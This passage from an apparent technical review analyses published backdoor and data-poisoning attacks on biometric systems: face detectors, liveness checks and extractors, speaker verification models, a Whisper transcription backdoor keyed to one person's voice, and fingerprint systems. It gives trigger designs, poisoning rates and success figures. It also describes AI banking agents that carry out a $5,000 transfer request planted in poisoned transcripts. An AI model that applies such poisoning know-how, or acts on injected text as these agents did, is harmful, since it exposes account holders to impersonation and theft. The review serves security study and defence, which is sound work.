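| Extractor | Patch | 99.0% | 20.5% | 97.8% | 19.8% |

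Across all 20 pipelines, the highest survival rates were 93.9% through shifted landmarks, 91.5% through the liveness detector, 84.1% through generated faces and 78.3% through the extractor. Le Roux and colleagues conclude that the extractor may not be the most interesting target for an attacker, although most earlier research focused on the matching step.

The maximum for shifted landmarks depends heavily on the liveness detector. With AENet, the wave pattern survived in 82% to 94% of cases. In the ten pipelines that used MobileNetV2, it survived in only 0.7% to 1.6%, because that model rejected nearly all the crooked faces. Generated faces with the wave pattern had a lower maximum, but their survival rate was between 68% and 84% in every pipeline.

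In the liveness rows, a low survival rate is poor evidence that a backdoor is harmless. The survival rate counts matches between different people who carry the same trigger, but the pictures in these tests show fakes, and a fraudster with Ana's photograph wants it to match Ana. The patch has a survival rate of only 1.2%, yet 43% of the fakes that carried it got past both the detector and the liveness detector.

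### Why the liveness check stops patches

The unpoisoned AENet makes few errors on ordinary pictures, but it rejected four-fifths of the live faces with a patch. Le Roux and colleagues call the liveness detector a bottleneck but did not test why. It probably rejects these faces because it learns to detect small differences in texture, colour and reflection between skin and a print or screen. A square of random pixels has hard edges and a texture unlike skin, so it resembles the printed material that the model was trained to reject. The patch's size does not seem to be the cause, since faces with a much larger mask pattern passed no more often. The wave pattern makes gradual changes across the whole face, and 79% of the faces with it passed.

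The optimised pattern failed for a different reason. Its shape was calculated from the network under attack, and it worked on 100% of fakes when Le Roux and colleagues tested the poisoned liveness detectors alone. In the full system, the face detector receives a picture that already contains the trigger, and the alignment step then rotates, crops and rescales everything. Le Roux and colleagues think this damages the pattern, which would explain why AENet accepted only 7% of the fakes with it. Glasses and waves keep their general shape through these changes. The optimised pattern did somewhat better against MobileNetV2, but its survival rate did not exceed 3.1% in any pipeline.

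Some systems also check the quality of a face picture. When Le Roux and colleagues added such a check before the liveness detector, the survival rates with a poisoned extractor were 51% for the patch, 45% for the mask and 30% for the wave pattern. The figure for the patch is puzzling, because an additional check can only remove pictures. The quality check passed 90.3% of the pictures with the patch. If the liveness detector accepts 20.5% of all such pictures, it can accept at most 22.7% of those that pass the quality check, but the reported figure is 59.4%. The two tests must have differed in some other way, so comparing them cannot show what a quality check adds.

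### How much of the success comes from the backdoor

As the results for extractors suggested, the wave pattern can succeed without any poisoning. Le Roux and colleagues do not report how often it or the patch survives in a pipeline with no backdoor, but their tables allow an estimate. The detection and liveness figures come from the runs in which only the extractor was poisoned. The match figure comes from the runs in which only the liveness detector was poisoned, so the extractor was honest. Those runs used pictures of fakes, which makes the estimates rough. All the figures below are for pipelines with MobileNetV1 and AENet:

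| Trigger and extractor | No backdoor (estimate) | Poisoned extractor | Poisoned detector, shifted landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, MobileFaceNet | 0.6% | 19.8% | 29.4% |
| Wave pattern, MobileFaceNet | 67% | 71.3% | 93.4% |
| Wave pattern, IRSE50 | 16% | 35.9% | 92.3% |

The 71.3% for the extractor is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor works, since the same wave pattern would probably survive about 67% of the time without one. The result for the patch is smaller but far more convincing.

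Shifting the landmarks remains much more effective. With IRSE50, the rate rises from about 16% to 92%, even though neither the extractor nor the liveness detector is backdoored. The patch alone made a clean MobileFaceNet match different people in only 2.9% of cases, compared with 83% when the landmarks were also wrong. Misalignment itself must therefore be making the extractor produce similar features for different faces.

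The choice of extractor also explains most of the variation in the liveness results. With the wave pattern as trigger, a poisoned liveness detector gave survival rates between 18.5% and 91.5%. The lowest rates all came from IRSE50, which rarely matched images of different people that carried the wave pattern. The highest came from RobFaceNet, a weak extractor that matched different people with the same patch about 12% of the time even without poisoning.

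The liveness detectors are another limitation of the study, which Le Roux and colleagues name as one of the main ones. The team trained simple live-or-fake classifiers on public data because they had little access to the private data and expert methods that companies use.

### Poisoning a liveness detector with correct labels

In the attacks above, the attacker labels fakes as live, which a reviewer could notice. Le Roux and colleagues cite two earlier backdoor attacks on liveness checks. A 2019 study by Bhalerao and others used a trigger based on brightness against a detector of replayed video. A later attack by Guo, Tondi and Barni used colour changes over time and was clean-label, meaning that the poisoned samples keep their correct labels.

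*Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki, 2025) also keeps the labels correct. The trigger is one picture of a fake, a face shown on a screen. Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki used a neural network to embed features of that picture in photographs of live people. The photographs looked almost unchanged and kept the label "live". A liveness detector trained on them was supposed to learn that the hidden features indicate a live person, and so accept the chosen fake.

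They tested two liveness detectors, STDN and PatchNet, on two public collections of videos: SiW, with 165 people, and OULU-NPU, with 55. In each case the trigger picture came from the other collection. These are the main results for their method:

| Collection and detector | Poisoning rate | Error before | Error after | Trigger accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiW, STDN | 50% | 12.7% | 19.1% | 100% |
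| SiW, PatchNet | 60% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 100% |
| OULU-NPU, PatchNet | 80% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 43% |

An older way of altering the photographs, which leaves visible stripes, reached 92% and 94% on SiW and 40% on OULU-NPU.

The poisoning rates are very high. They presumably refer to the live photographs, since the attacker replaces only those, but the attacker still has to alter at least half of them. A supplier who delivers the whole collection could do this, but not someone who can only add a few pictures to a large one. Le Roux and colleagues, who used false labels, needed a poisoning rate of only 10%.

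Iwamatsu and colleagues argue that the attack is hard to notice because overall accuracy barely changes. That holds for PatchNet in the table, but STDN's error rose by half, which an ordinary accuracy test could reveal. STDN was also trained only on printed fakes in that experiment and then tested on fakes shown on screens, which makes it an easier target. In another SiW test, where the faces varied in pose and expression, the attack on STDN did not succeed without harming accuracy.

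The backdoor also admits only one chosen fake, while the triggers of Le Roux and colleagues work on many. Iwamatsu and colleagues tested it digitally and on the liveness detector alone, so they did not measure whether it would still work in a complete system.

### Tests in front of a camera

All the survival rates above come from digital tests, in which Le Roux and colleagues used a computer to add triggers to existing pictures of 256 people. They also ran a few physical tests with an ordinary webcam.

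Le Roux and colleagues printed the triggers for the face detector attacks on white paper. The attack that generates faces worked reliably, with a survival rate above 95% when the accomplice and the attacker used the same pattern. The attack that shifts landmarks was the most successful in the digital tests but did not transfer well to printed triggers. The detector's output flickered between the correct and the false landmarks, and they did not calculate a survival rate.

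Le Roux and colleagues used a plain beige sticky note as the trigger for the extractor. The poisoned extractor matched people with the note in 100% of digital tests. Ten people then held up a real note in front of the full system in nine sessions over two days. The survival rate was about 70% for pictures taken on the same day but about 20% for pictures from different days, which they attribute to changes in conditions such as lighting. The lower figure is more relevant to a real attack, because an accomplice would normally enrol some time before anyone else uses the trigger. The backdoor also failed when fingers covered two or more sides of the note or when someone had drawn on it.

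### An honest model and a dishonest enrolment

An accomplice at enrolment can produce much the same result without any backdoor, as with the patterned mask described earlier. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) developed this attack in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* and call it the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA), although nobody alters the model. The pattern usually covers the area around the eyes.

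The attack works because extractors rely on a small part of the face to tell people apart. When Chen, Shen and colleagues covered the eyes and nose in pictures of different people, the embeddings became noticeably more similar. Covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. A pattern over the eyes therefore hides much of what distinguishes two people and gives both the same strong features.

Earlier enrolment attacks depended on knowing who would use them. In face morphing, the attacker enrols a blend of several people's faces. UniID adds a disguise calculated from photographs of the attackers, but according to Chen, Shen and colleagues, its success rate falls almost to zero with ten attackers. FIBA does not need photographs of the attackers, so the accomplice can pass the pattern on to strangers.

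Chen, Shen and colleagues optimised the pattern on one extractor and tried it on five others. When they used pictures from CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-quality celebrity photographs, to optimise it, the other extractors matched different people wearing the pattern in 92% to almost 100% of cases. With lower-quality pictures, the rate sometimes fell to about 52%. For comparison, they also designed a pattern to make its wearer match an accomplice who had enrolled with a bare face. This worked in 82% to 97% of cases on the extractor used for the design, but in as few as 0.2% on the others. Wearing the pattern at both enrolment and login makes the attack much easier, for the same reason that an all-to-one backdoor is easier than universal impersonation.

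They also tested five commercial face comparison services. The physical tests involved five enrolled volunteers and five others who wore their patterns, which gives 25 pairs per service:

| Service | Digital success rate | Physical success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 96% |
| Face++ | 100% | 96% |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 56% |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 32% |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 8% |

Finally, they tested the attack on three recognition devices with built-in liveness checks. With up to three tries per person, it succeeded for 13, 25 and 5 of the 25 pairs. When the attackers also wore ordinary face masks, it succeeded for all 25 on every device. The devices are advertised as recognizing people in face masks, and a mask leaves little of the face visible apart from the pattern.

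Le Roux and colleagues ran FIBA through their own pipelines, where its survival rate was 22% to 26%. The rate for a patch with a poisoned extractor was only 18% to 21%. An attacker who already has an accomplice may therefore gain little from poisoning the extractor, except that the patch is smaller and less conspicuous than the FIBA pattern. The liveness check was again the main obstacle, rejecting about three-quarters of the faces with the pattern. Repeated attempts could weaken that protection. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of success, three attempts would give a 56% chance of getting in.

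Inspecting the model for a backdoor would not prevent FIBA, because the model has not been tampered with. Chen, Shen and colleagues tried to retrain an extractor to resist such patterns, but it could also no longer recognise ordinary faces. They recommend checking for patches and liveness at enrolment, and asking people to remove face masks at login. In their survey, users reported that staff rarely supervised them at enrolment or login, and some systems let people enrol by uploading a picture.

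## How the method carries over to voice recognition

Poisoning carries over easily to voice models, because their training also rewards any feature that predicts the right label, including a click in the background. It is much harder to use such a backdoor to get into the account of someone who enrolled after training. Researchers have partly solved this problem, but the highest success rates come from tests with a lenient match threshold.

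### From a recording to an embedding

*EmoBack*, a master's thesis (Schoof, 2024), explains how speech is converted into input for a neural network. The microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, and a converter measures that signal thousands of times per second. Software then cuts the recording into short overlapping frames, measures each frame's energy at each frequency, and groups the frequencies into bands that roughly follow human hearing. With a new frame every 10 milliseconds and 80 bands, three seconds of speech become a grid of about 300 by 80 numbers. The network condenses this grid into a single embedding.

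A voice system often asks a new customer for several recordings x₁ to xₙ and stores the average of their embeddings as the template:

v = (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

Here f is the extractor. The comparison then works as it does for faces.

Speaker identification, speaker verification and speech transcription use similar networks, but a result for one may not hold for the others. Speaker identification determines who is speaking, usually by picking a name from a fixed list, so it is a closed-set task. Speaker verification, the one of the three used to protect bank accounts, checks whether the speaker is a particular person. That person may have enrolled long after the network was trained, so the task is open-set. Speech transcription determines what was said and should give the same words whoever says them.

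Studies of verification usually report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. In the studies below, this rate ranges from about 2% to 24%, far above the false acceptance rate of one in 10,000 that NIST requires for other biometrics. The attacked systems were therefore much less strict than a good face recognition system.

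### Why one trigger does not open new accounts

Suppose an attacker uses a quiet tone instead of a coloured square and labels the recordings containing it "Erik". A verification model then learns to place recordings with the tone near Erik's voice. This does not help the attacker impersonate Ana, who enrolled later and whose template lies somewhere else.

An all-to-one backdoor would avoid this problem with an accomplice, but the voice studies below attempted the harder task of matching people who enrolled normally.

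Attaching the tone to every speaker in the training data is the obvious remedy, but it tends to fail, for reasons Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*. Training pulls the tone towards everybody's voice while pushing different people's voices apart. The extractor may then fail to learn the tone, or it may learn it by moving everyone's voices close together, which makes it useless for verification.

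### A trigger for each group of voices

Zhai and colleagues used several triggers instead of one. They ran the training recordings through an ordinary extractor, averaged each speaker's embeddings, and sorted the speakers into 20 groups of similar voices. Each group got its own trigger, a quiet tone at a particular frequency, with a poisoning rate of 15%. The embeddings of speakers in a group lie close together, so an extractor trained on the poisoned recordings can place the group's tone among them while keeping the groups apart.

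Ana belongs to none of these groups, but the extractor places her template near those of people who sound like her. If her template is close to one of the groups, that group's tone will also land near it. In the two-dimensional example from the beginning, with a threshold of 0.90, seven evenly spaced triggers would cover the whole circle. Covering a space with hundreds of dimensions would take far more, so the attack depends on new customers resembling the people in the training data.

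The attacker does not know which tone fits Ana, so Zhai and colleagues played all 20 in turn and counted a success if the system accepted any of them. They tested two extractor designs, called d-vector and x-vector, on two public collections of speech. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, with the equal error rate on ordinary speech in brackets:

| Extractor and collection | No poisoning | One tone for everyone | One tone per group |
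|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 2.5% (4.3%) | 0.0% (7.7%) | 63.5% (5.3%) |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 4.0% (12.0%) | 99.5% (21.1%) | 52.0% (13.0%) |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 0.0% (3.1%) | 0.0% (4.0%) | 47.3% (4.0%) |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 0.8% (11.3%) | 2.5% (19.7%) | 45.0% (15.7%) |

The middle column shows both predicted failures. The single tone usually did nothing, and in the one case where it opened almost every account, the error rate on ordinary speech nearly doubled. With one tone per group, about half the accounts opened and performance on ordinary speech mostly held up, although the x-vector model on VoxCeleb became noticeably worse. Zhai and colleagues recalculated the match threshold for every model, which makes these figures more trustworthy than higher ones measured at a fixed threshold.

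The method's main weakness is the number of attempts it needs. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) also describes the need for several triggers as the method's drawback. If exactly one tone fits each vulnerable customer and the system allows three attempts, the attacker can try only three of the 20 tones, and the best result falls from 63.5% to about 9.5%.

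The method may also depend on small data sets. Zhai and colleagues used 630 speakers from TIMIT and 500 from VoxCeleb. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (Fortier, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method failed on large collections such as VoxCeleb2, whose training set has 5,994 speakers, but gives no figures for this failure.

### One trigger for everyone

*MASTERKEY* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) returned to a single trigger, a synthetic voice whose embedding lies near the average of many speakers' embeddings. (A different group developed the master key for faces.) The average is a natural place for a trigger that has to resemble everyone, because it keeps the overall distance to the speakers as small as possible. To poison the training data, the attacker labels recordings of this voice with the names of all the training speakers, which draws the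 speakers' embeddings and the trigger's closer together.

The attacker in this study publishes a poisoned data set or a poisoned model and waits for a company to use it. Guo, Chen and colleagues trained six existing models further on poisoned data, in different combinations, to produce 53 poisoned models. In each model they enrolled the same 310 people, none of whom were in the training data. These were a fifth of the speakers in TIMIT and a fifth of those in LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The 16,430 enrolled speakers they report attacking are these 310 people counted once for each model.

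These are the results when they fed the trigger directly into the models ("over the line") and 15% of each training speaker's audio was poisoned:

| Model | Success without poisoning | Success with poisoning | Equal error rate before | Equal error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% | 4.8% | 5.7% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7% | 78.3% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
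| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| AERT | 0% | 77.8% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| ECAPA | 64.1% | 79.6% | 5.6% | 9.6% |

With a second training loss, the success rates were between 71% and 100%, and the equal error rates rose to between 9% and 17%.

Before poisoning, VGG-M and ECAPA already accepted the trigger, a synthetic voice, for more than half of the people. The voice was therefore an effective adversarial example against these two models, and poisoning accounts for only part of the attack's success on them. The results for the other four models are much better evidence of a backdoor.

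Guo, Chen and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate in steps from 15% to 1% on four of the models. The attack's success rate on D-Vector dropped to zero when the poisoning rate was below 9%. On ResNet-50 and AERT, it started at about 80% and was still around 40% when only 1% of the audio was poisoned. On VGG-M, it varied between 87.5% and 43%, but 43% is below the 52.2% measured with no poisoning. Across the models, the success rate at a poisoning rate of 3% was around 50%.

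These rates cover only the additional training data, all of which the attacker supplied. The number of speakers in that data mattered too. When Guo, Chen and colleagues poisoned a model with TIMIT recordings and then enrolled all 921 LibriSpeech speakers, the attack opened 201 accounts with 100 poisoned speakers, 862 with 300, and all 921 with 400. For D-Vector, the attack worked only if they also poisoned the recordings of at least three-quarters of the training speakers.

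### Through the air and over the telephone

An attacker usually cannot feed an audio file directly into a bank's model, so the sound has to pass through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone, or through a telephone network. Each of these changes the sound.

To test the attack over the air, Guo, Chen and colleagues played the trigger from a loudspeaker, recorded it on a phone at distances between 20 centimetres and one metre, and used the recordings to attack four poisoned models. The success rate was mostly above 80% and did not clearly fall with distance. They did not test longer distances, partly because the trigger would have to be louder, which would distort it and might alert the victim.

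A telephone line is a greater obstacle because it carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz. The line would remove most of the tones that Zhai and colleagues used. Guo, Chen and colleagues recreated their method with 40 tones between 0 and 20,000 hertz, and if these were evenly spaced, only six would get through.

Their own trigger is a voice, so more of it survives transmission over the telephone. The success rate still fell noticeably when they ignored the telephone's effects, so they poisoned the models with a version of the trigger that simulated them. They report a consistent success rate of 80% over the telephone across all six models, but also give an average of over 60% for the poisoned models without explaining the difference. They tested calls between two phones, with the model at the receiving end, and did not call a bank or any other commercial service.

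The tests did not include a liveness detector either. In complete face recognition systems, the liveness detector often stopped the trigger. A detector for replayed or synthetic speech might also stop the MASTERKEY trigger, which is synthetic speech played from a loudspeaker. Neither Guo, Chen and colleagues nor Zhai and colleagues tested this.

### Why universal impersonation seems easier with voices

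Universal impersonation never exceeded a 15.2% success rate on modern face extractors, but MASTERKEY reached 100% on one voice model and over 70% on the others. Both kinds of system compare embeddings by a fixed rule, so they should present the same geometric obstacle. The match threshold probably explains much of the difference in success rates.

Guo, Chen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if the similarity exceeded 0.75, whatever poisoning had done to the model. Their own figures suggest that this threshold no longer separated ordinary people. Suppose that the trigger has an average similarity of m to the templates v₁ to vₙ, all of length 1. The sum of the templates must then have a length of at least n · m, which sets a minimum for how similar the templates are to one another:

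average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) = |v₁ + … + vₙ|² / n² ≥ m²

In the largest test with the 921 LibriSpeech speakers, the average similarity between the trigger and the templates was 0.92, so the average similarity between two templates was at least 0.92², or about 0.85. Since no similarity can exceed 1, more than a third of the pairs of templates must have a similarity above 0.75. At a threshold of 0.75, the system would therefore accept two different speakers as the same person in more than a third of pairs, and an attacker would hardly need the trigger.

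Guo, Chen and colleagues compared outsiders with 900 other speakers using an unpoisoned model of the same type. Even the most similar of the 900 had an average similarity of only a little over 0.7, so poisoning must have made the model's representations of different speakers much more similar. Zhai and colleagues predicted this collapse for a single trigger, although here it may have been mild enough that a higher threshold could still separate the speakers.

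The equal error rate would not reveal the problem because it is calculated at whatever threshold makes the false acceptance and false rejection rates equal for each model. D-Vector's equal error rate of 5.7% may come from a threshold far above 0.75, and it is unknown whether the trigger would still match there. An experimenter would have to report the success rate and the false acceptance rate at the same threshold to find out.

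The comparison with earlier attacks has a related flaw. Guo, Chen and colleagues write that they reproduced the method of Zhai and colleagues, but their six TIMIT figures for the unpoisoned model and the two earlier attacks are identical to those Zhai and colleagues published. If they copied these figures, the comparison mixes success rates measured at two different thresholds.

The models probably also contribute. D-Vector, which gave the perfect score, has only two layers. All six models were far less accurate than the face extractors, and the weaker face extractors also tended to give the best results. However, weak models cannot be the whole explanation, because AERT had the highest initial error rate of the six and did not accept the trigger for anyone until it was poisoned.

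*A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (2023) attacks a Siamese network, the design behind the master key for faces, and uses recordings of the attacker as the trigger. The network learns during training to return a match for those recordings, so the attacker does not need to know anything about the people who enrol later.

### Choosing the nearest training speaker

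Fortier and colleagues targeted particular people rather than trying to open every account. Their triggers were clicks from objects such as pens and keyboards, each lasting 220 milliseconds and added at a random point in the recording. They tied each click to one training speaker by changing labels, and tested the attack on both identification and verification.

In the identification tests, the model had to choose among the 5,994 speakers in VoxCeleb2. With one click and one target, the attack succeeded in 97.5% of cases, although the attackers had altered less than 1% of the training segments. With 50 clicks for 50 targets, the average success rate was between 60% and 69%, depending on how loud the clicks were. Some targets were much easier to impersonate than others. Accuracy on ordinary speech never fell much more than one percentage point below its original 92.2%.

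Using the same click for 20 targets lowered the average success rate to 5.1%, almost exactly the 5% expected if the click made the model select one of the targets at random. In nearly all the other cases, the model did output one of the remaining 19 targets. The click still triggered the backdoor, but it could not determine which target the model selected because it was the same for all of them.

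For verification, Fortier and colleagues gave each victim a stand-in, the training speaker with the most similar voice. The model should map an impostor's recording with the correct click close to the stand-in's voice, and therefore close to the victim's if the two voices are similar enough.

The first test reused the 20 targets from the identification test and paired each with the most similar enrolled person. The similarities were between 0.33 and 0.73, and the success rates were mostly below 20%. The second test used the 20 closest pairs among 1,211 enrolled people, with similarities between 0.75 and 0.98. Several attacks on pairs above 0.80 succeeded more than 90% of the time, but others failed despite a high similarity. In both tests, the equal error rate rose from 2.4% to at most 2.6%.

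The second test shows how well the attack can work on favourable victims, who made up fewer than 2% of the enrolled people. Most people's nearest training speaker had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70. A similarity of 0.98 is also suspiciously high for two different people. Some of these pairs may be one person filed under two names, in which case an attack on them would be a closed-set attack.

The attacker also needs a recording of the victim to find the stand-in, and could instead use it to try to clone the victim's voice without poisoning anything. The backdoor may still have an advantage if the liveness detector catches cloned speech, since the impostor could speak live and add only a click. But Fortier and colleagues added all their clicks digitally, so it is unclear how well a real click in a room would work.

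### Tone of voice and ultrasound

A trigger can be a tone of voice instead of an added sound. *EmoBack* (Schoof, Conti and colleagues, 2024), the paper that accompanied Schoof's thesis, uses an emotional tone, such as sadness. The researchers took recordings of people speaking in that tone and labelled them as the target speaker. They imagine a suspect who speaks sadly on the telephone so that a police system identifies the caller as somebody harmless.

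The attack needs changed labels, a poisoning rate of 5% or 10%, and a system that chooses from a fixed list of speakers. The highest success rate was 98.9%, on a Chinese dataset with only ten speakers. The rate was lower on a small English-language dataset with 24 actors.

The best result used a neutral tone as the trigger, which is how most people speak most of the time. A model with this backdoor would probably mistake many ordinary callers for the target. Schoof and colleagues report high accuracy on clean speech, but that figure may not reflect this problem, because their method removes or relabels the training speakers' recordings in the trigger tone. Sadness would be a more practical trigger, and it reached about 94% to 95% on the English recordings in ESD with the two stronger models.

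People nearby cannot hear an ultrasonic trigger. *Can You Hear It?* (Koffas and Conti, 2021) planted one in speech recognition models, which recognise words instead of people. The attack reached a 100% success rate with less than 1% of the data poisoned, and playing the trigger through the air also influenced an Android app.

An attacker could in principle also play ultrasound while somebody enrols, so that the template contains a sound the attacker can repeat later. This would require access to the enrolment site at the time. If the model is untouched, this would be an enrolment attack, like the patterned mask for faces, not a backdoor. Koffas and Conti did not show that it would work, because they poisoned the training data and did not attack speaker verification.

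Either version also needs equipment that preserves the sound. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* puts such triggers at 18,000 to 22,000 hertz. A recording with 16,000 measurements per second, the rate in Schoof's experiments, can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 hertz, and the highest frequency a telephone line carries is well below that. The trigger would therefore disappear unless the microphone distorted it into lower frequencies.

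### When a person's own voice is the trigger

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, October 2026), a study from Imperial College London, planted backdoors that respond to the natural voice of one chosen person, which removed the need to play or add any sound. Help Net Security's *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* is named after one of the tests. The study attacks transcription, not authentication, so it does not show that anyone can get into another person's account by voice.

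The attacker in this study can continue training a speech model but has no access to it once it is in use. A dishonest model provider or an insider could be in this position. The model first learns to tell speakers apart, then learns to produce the attacker's chosen text when one target speaks while transcribing other people normally. Two minutes of the target's real speech and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program were enough.

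The attacker in effect turns part of a transcription model into a hidden speaker recogniser. This works because the model retains information about the speaker's identity, even though transcription doesn't require it. Krčo and colleagues distinguished the target from other speakers with about 98% accuracy using a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers, even when they skipped the first stage, which makes identity much more prominent in those numbers.

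The main target was the actor Judi Dench, and the simplest backdoor replaced the transcript of anything she said with a fixed phrase. The tests used real recordings from sessions not in the training data. OpenAI's Whisper-medium produced the phrase for 90.2% of her clips and for 1.7% of clips from other speakers in the same collection. NVIDIA's Parakeet reached 97.0% with no false activations in that test. For four other actors, the success rate on Whisper-medium was only 50% to 68%.

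The backdoor can also mistake one person for another, like any other speaker recogniser. When Krčo and colleagues tested Whisper-medium with the 16 voices closest to Naomi Watts's, 10.9% of the clips triggered the backdoor. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that takes audio directly, were much less selective. On one standard collection of ordinary speech, they produced the attacker's phrase for 19% and 26% of clips.

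Ordinary transcription also got worse. On the same collection, Whisper-medium's word error rate, which measures how many words the model gets wrong relative to the correct text, rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, while Parakeet's rose only from 9.2% to 10.3%. An operator who compared the altered Whisper with the original would have a good chance of noticing the change.

Two other tests had subtler outputs. In one, the poisoned model was supposed to reverse the meaning of what Dench said by adding or removing a negation. It did so in 35.0% of suitable clips, compared with 3.4% for an unpoisoned model, but the poisoning also raised the word error rate on ordinary speech to nearly 20% on one collection.

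In the other test, Whisper-medium added a request for a $5,000 transfer to 93.2% of the transcripts of Dench's speech. Krčo and colleagues passed some of these transcripts to AI agents with access to a simulated bank. The agents made the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases, depending on which language model controlled them. They received only text that appeared to come from the user, so they had no reason to distrust the voice. Even flawless speaker verification before transcription would not have helped, because Dench really was speaking.

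Sound quality affects this trigger as well. The success rate of the fixed phrase on Whisper-medium fell from 90.2% to 81.4% with background noise and to 83.5% with moderate echo. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies reduced it to an average of 53.2% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points. A deviation that large is possible only if one run failed almost completely and another succeeded almost every time. An attacker could therefore not rely on the backdoor over the telephone without testing the finished model.

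Krčo and colleagues also tested what happens to backdoors targeting Dev Patel and Naomi Watts when a user trains the model further on clean recordings. On Whisper-medium, the success rate fell from 55% and 66% to at most 2.3%, even when the new recordings did not include the target. Someone who adapts this model to a new language or subject might therefore remove the backdoor without knowing about it.

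The smaller Qwen model kept much more of its backdoor. After further training on recordings of European Parliament speeches, the backdoor's success rate fell from 42% to 19% for Patel, but only from 51% to 46% for Watts. Training on recordings of other celebrities lowered it to 3% for Patel and 30% for Watts. It reached zero for both only when the new data included their own voices with correct transcripts. Krčo and colleagues list as a limitation that the backdoor does not survive retraining on clean data, but their results support this only for Whisper.

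## Whether the method carries over to fingerprint recognition

The claim that backdoor attacks would work on fingerprint recognition is mainly an inference from face recognition. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that plants a backdoor in a fingerprint matcher or liveness detector by poisoning its training data. The closest studies either fool untampered fingerprint models or corrupt stored templates. In their early work on poisoning, Chen and colleagues list both fingerprint identification and face recognition as security-sensitive uses of neural networks, but they illustrate the attack on faces.

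The lack of experiments does not show that fingerprint systems are safe. The risk depends on which of their parts learn from examples and whether a trigger can reach those parts through the sensor.

### Minutiae and embeddings

For each minutia (a ridge ending or fork), a conventional matcher stores the position and the direction of the ridge. Suppose Ana's template contains four minutiae. At login she puts her finger down slightly off-centre, and the sensor captures only three of them. The matcher shifts and rotates the new print until as many points as possible lie on top of the stored ones. It then counts the pairs that agree within a fixed tolerance, here 2 units of distance and 10 degrees:

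| Template (x, y, direction) | Login print | Login print after the shift | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 20, 90°) | (15, 17, 92°) | (10, 20, 92°) | yes |
| (35, 40, 30°) | (41, 37, 34°) | (36, 40, 34°) | yes |
| (50, 15, 170°) | (54, 12, 168°) | (49, 15, 168°) | yes |
| (62, 48, 75°) | not captured | – | no |

A simple score divides the square of the number of matched pairs by the product of the two totals, which gives 3² / (4 × 3) = 0.75. Because programmers chose the tolerances and the formula, poisoned training data cannot corrupt such a matcher. Other attacks still apply. *On the vulnerability of fingerprint verification systems to fake fingerprint attacks* (2022), first presented in 2006, tested NIST's minutiae-based reference matcher and a ridge-based one with imitations of real fingers.

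DeepPrint and similar systems use a neural network to turn the whole print into a fixed-length embedding, which they compare in the same way as a face embedding. In principle, an all-to-one backdoor could work in this network as it does in a face extractor, and universal impersonation would meet the same geometric obstacle.

Some systems fall between these two designs, matching by fixed rules but using a network to find the minutiae. Poisoning that network could matter even though the matcher is unpoisoned. If the network reported the same set of minutiae whenever a trigger appeared, two people with the trigger would match under the ordinary rules. Le Roux and colleagues' poisoned face detectors exploited an unpoisoned extractor in much the same way, but nobody seems to have tried this with fingerprints.

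The designs vary, as entries to the Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet) show. The competition has compared software for detecting fake fingers since 2009. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) describes three entries for contact scanners. The company JIIOV uses one network to find key points for matching and another to judge liveness. Dermalog's software crops small images around the minutiae and passes them to a network. The UNIFESP team runs the print through existing networks without changing their weights, then trains a conventional classifier on their outputs.

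### What has to be true for the attack to transfer

The argument that face backdoors carry over to fingerprints has four premises:

- The component under attack learns from examples.
- An attacker can alter some of those examples.
- Training can tie a trigger to a false result.
- The trigger survives the sensor.

**Learning.** Embedding networks, learned minutiae extractors and many liveness detectors meet this condition. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Fingerprint Biometrics* (Galbally, Fierrez and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes detectors that add hardware to the sensor, for example to measure sweat or blood pressure, from those that use software. Altered fingerprint images would not affect a hardware check that applies a fixed limit to a measurement. Learned software detectors are common, however, and *Deep Learning based Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection* (Li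 and Ramachandra, 2023) surveys them for contact scanners, contactless devices and smartphones.

In a system with a conventional matcher and a learned liveness detector, an attacker could not poison the matcher, but could try to make the liveness detector accept a fake. The clean matcher would then recognise a good copy of Ana's finger as Ana's, just as a clean face extractor recognises her photograph.

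**Access to the examples.** LivDet 2025 gives some idea of where developers get their data, because the organisers supplied none and entrants had to choose and declare their own collections. UNIFESP and JIIOV used the LivDet collections from 2009, 2011, 2013 and 2015. Dermalog and JIIOV used the 2021 collection and added private recordings. JIIOV also used synthetic prints.

An attacker who altered a popular collection before developers downloaded it could therefore reach several systems at once. Declaring which collection was used does not establish that the copy is intact. Counting the images would not reveal the tampering if the attacker replaced some images, as Iwamatsu and colleagues did with faces, instead of adding more. The competition did not include a check for tampering, so it is evidence only of an opportunity for attack.

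An attacker might need to alter relatively few fingerprint images. The LivDet 2025 test set has 6,393 images from one of its two contact scanners. In a training set of that size, the 10% poisoning rate that was enough for face liveness detectors would mean altering about 640 images.

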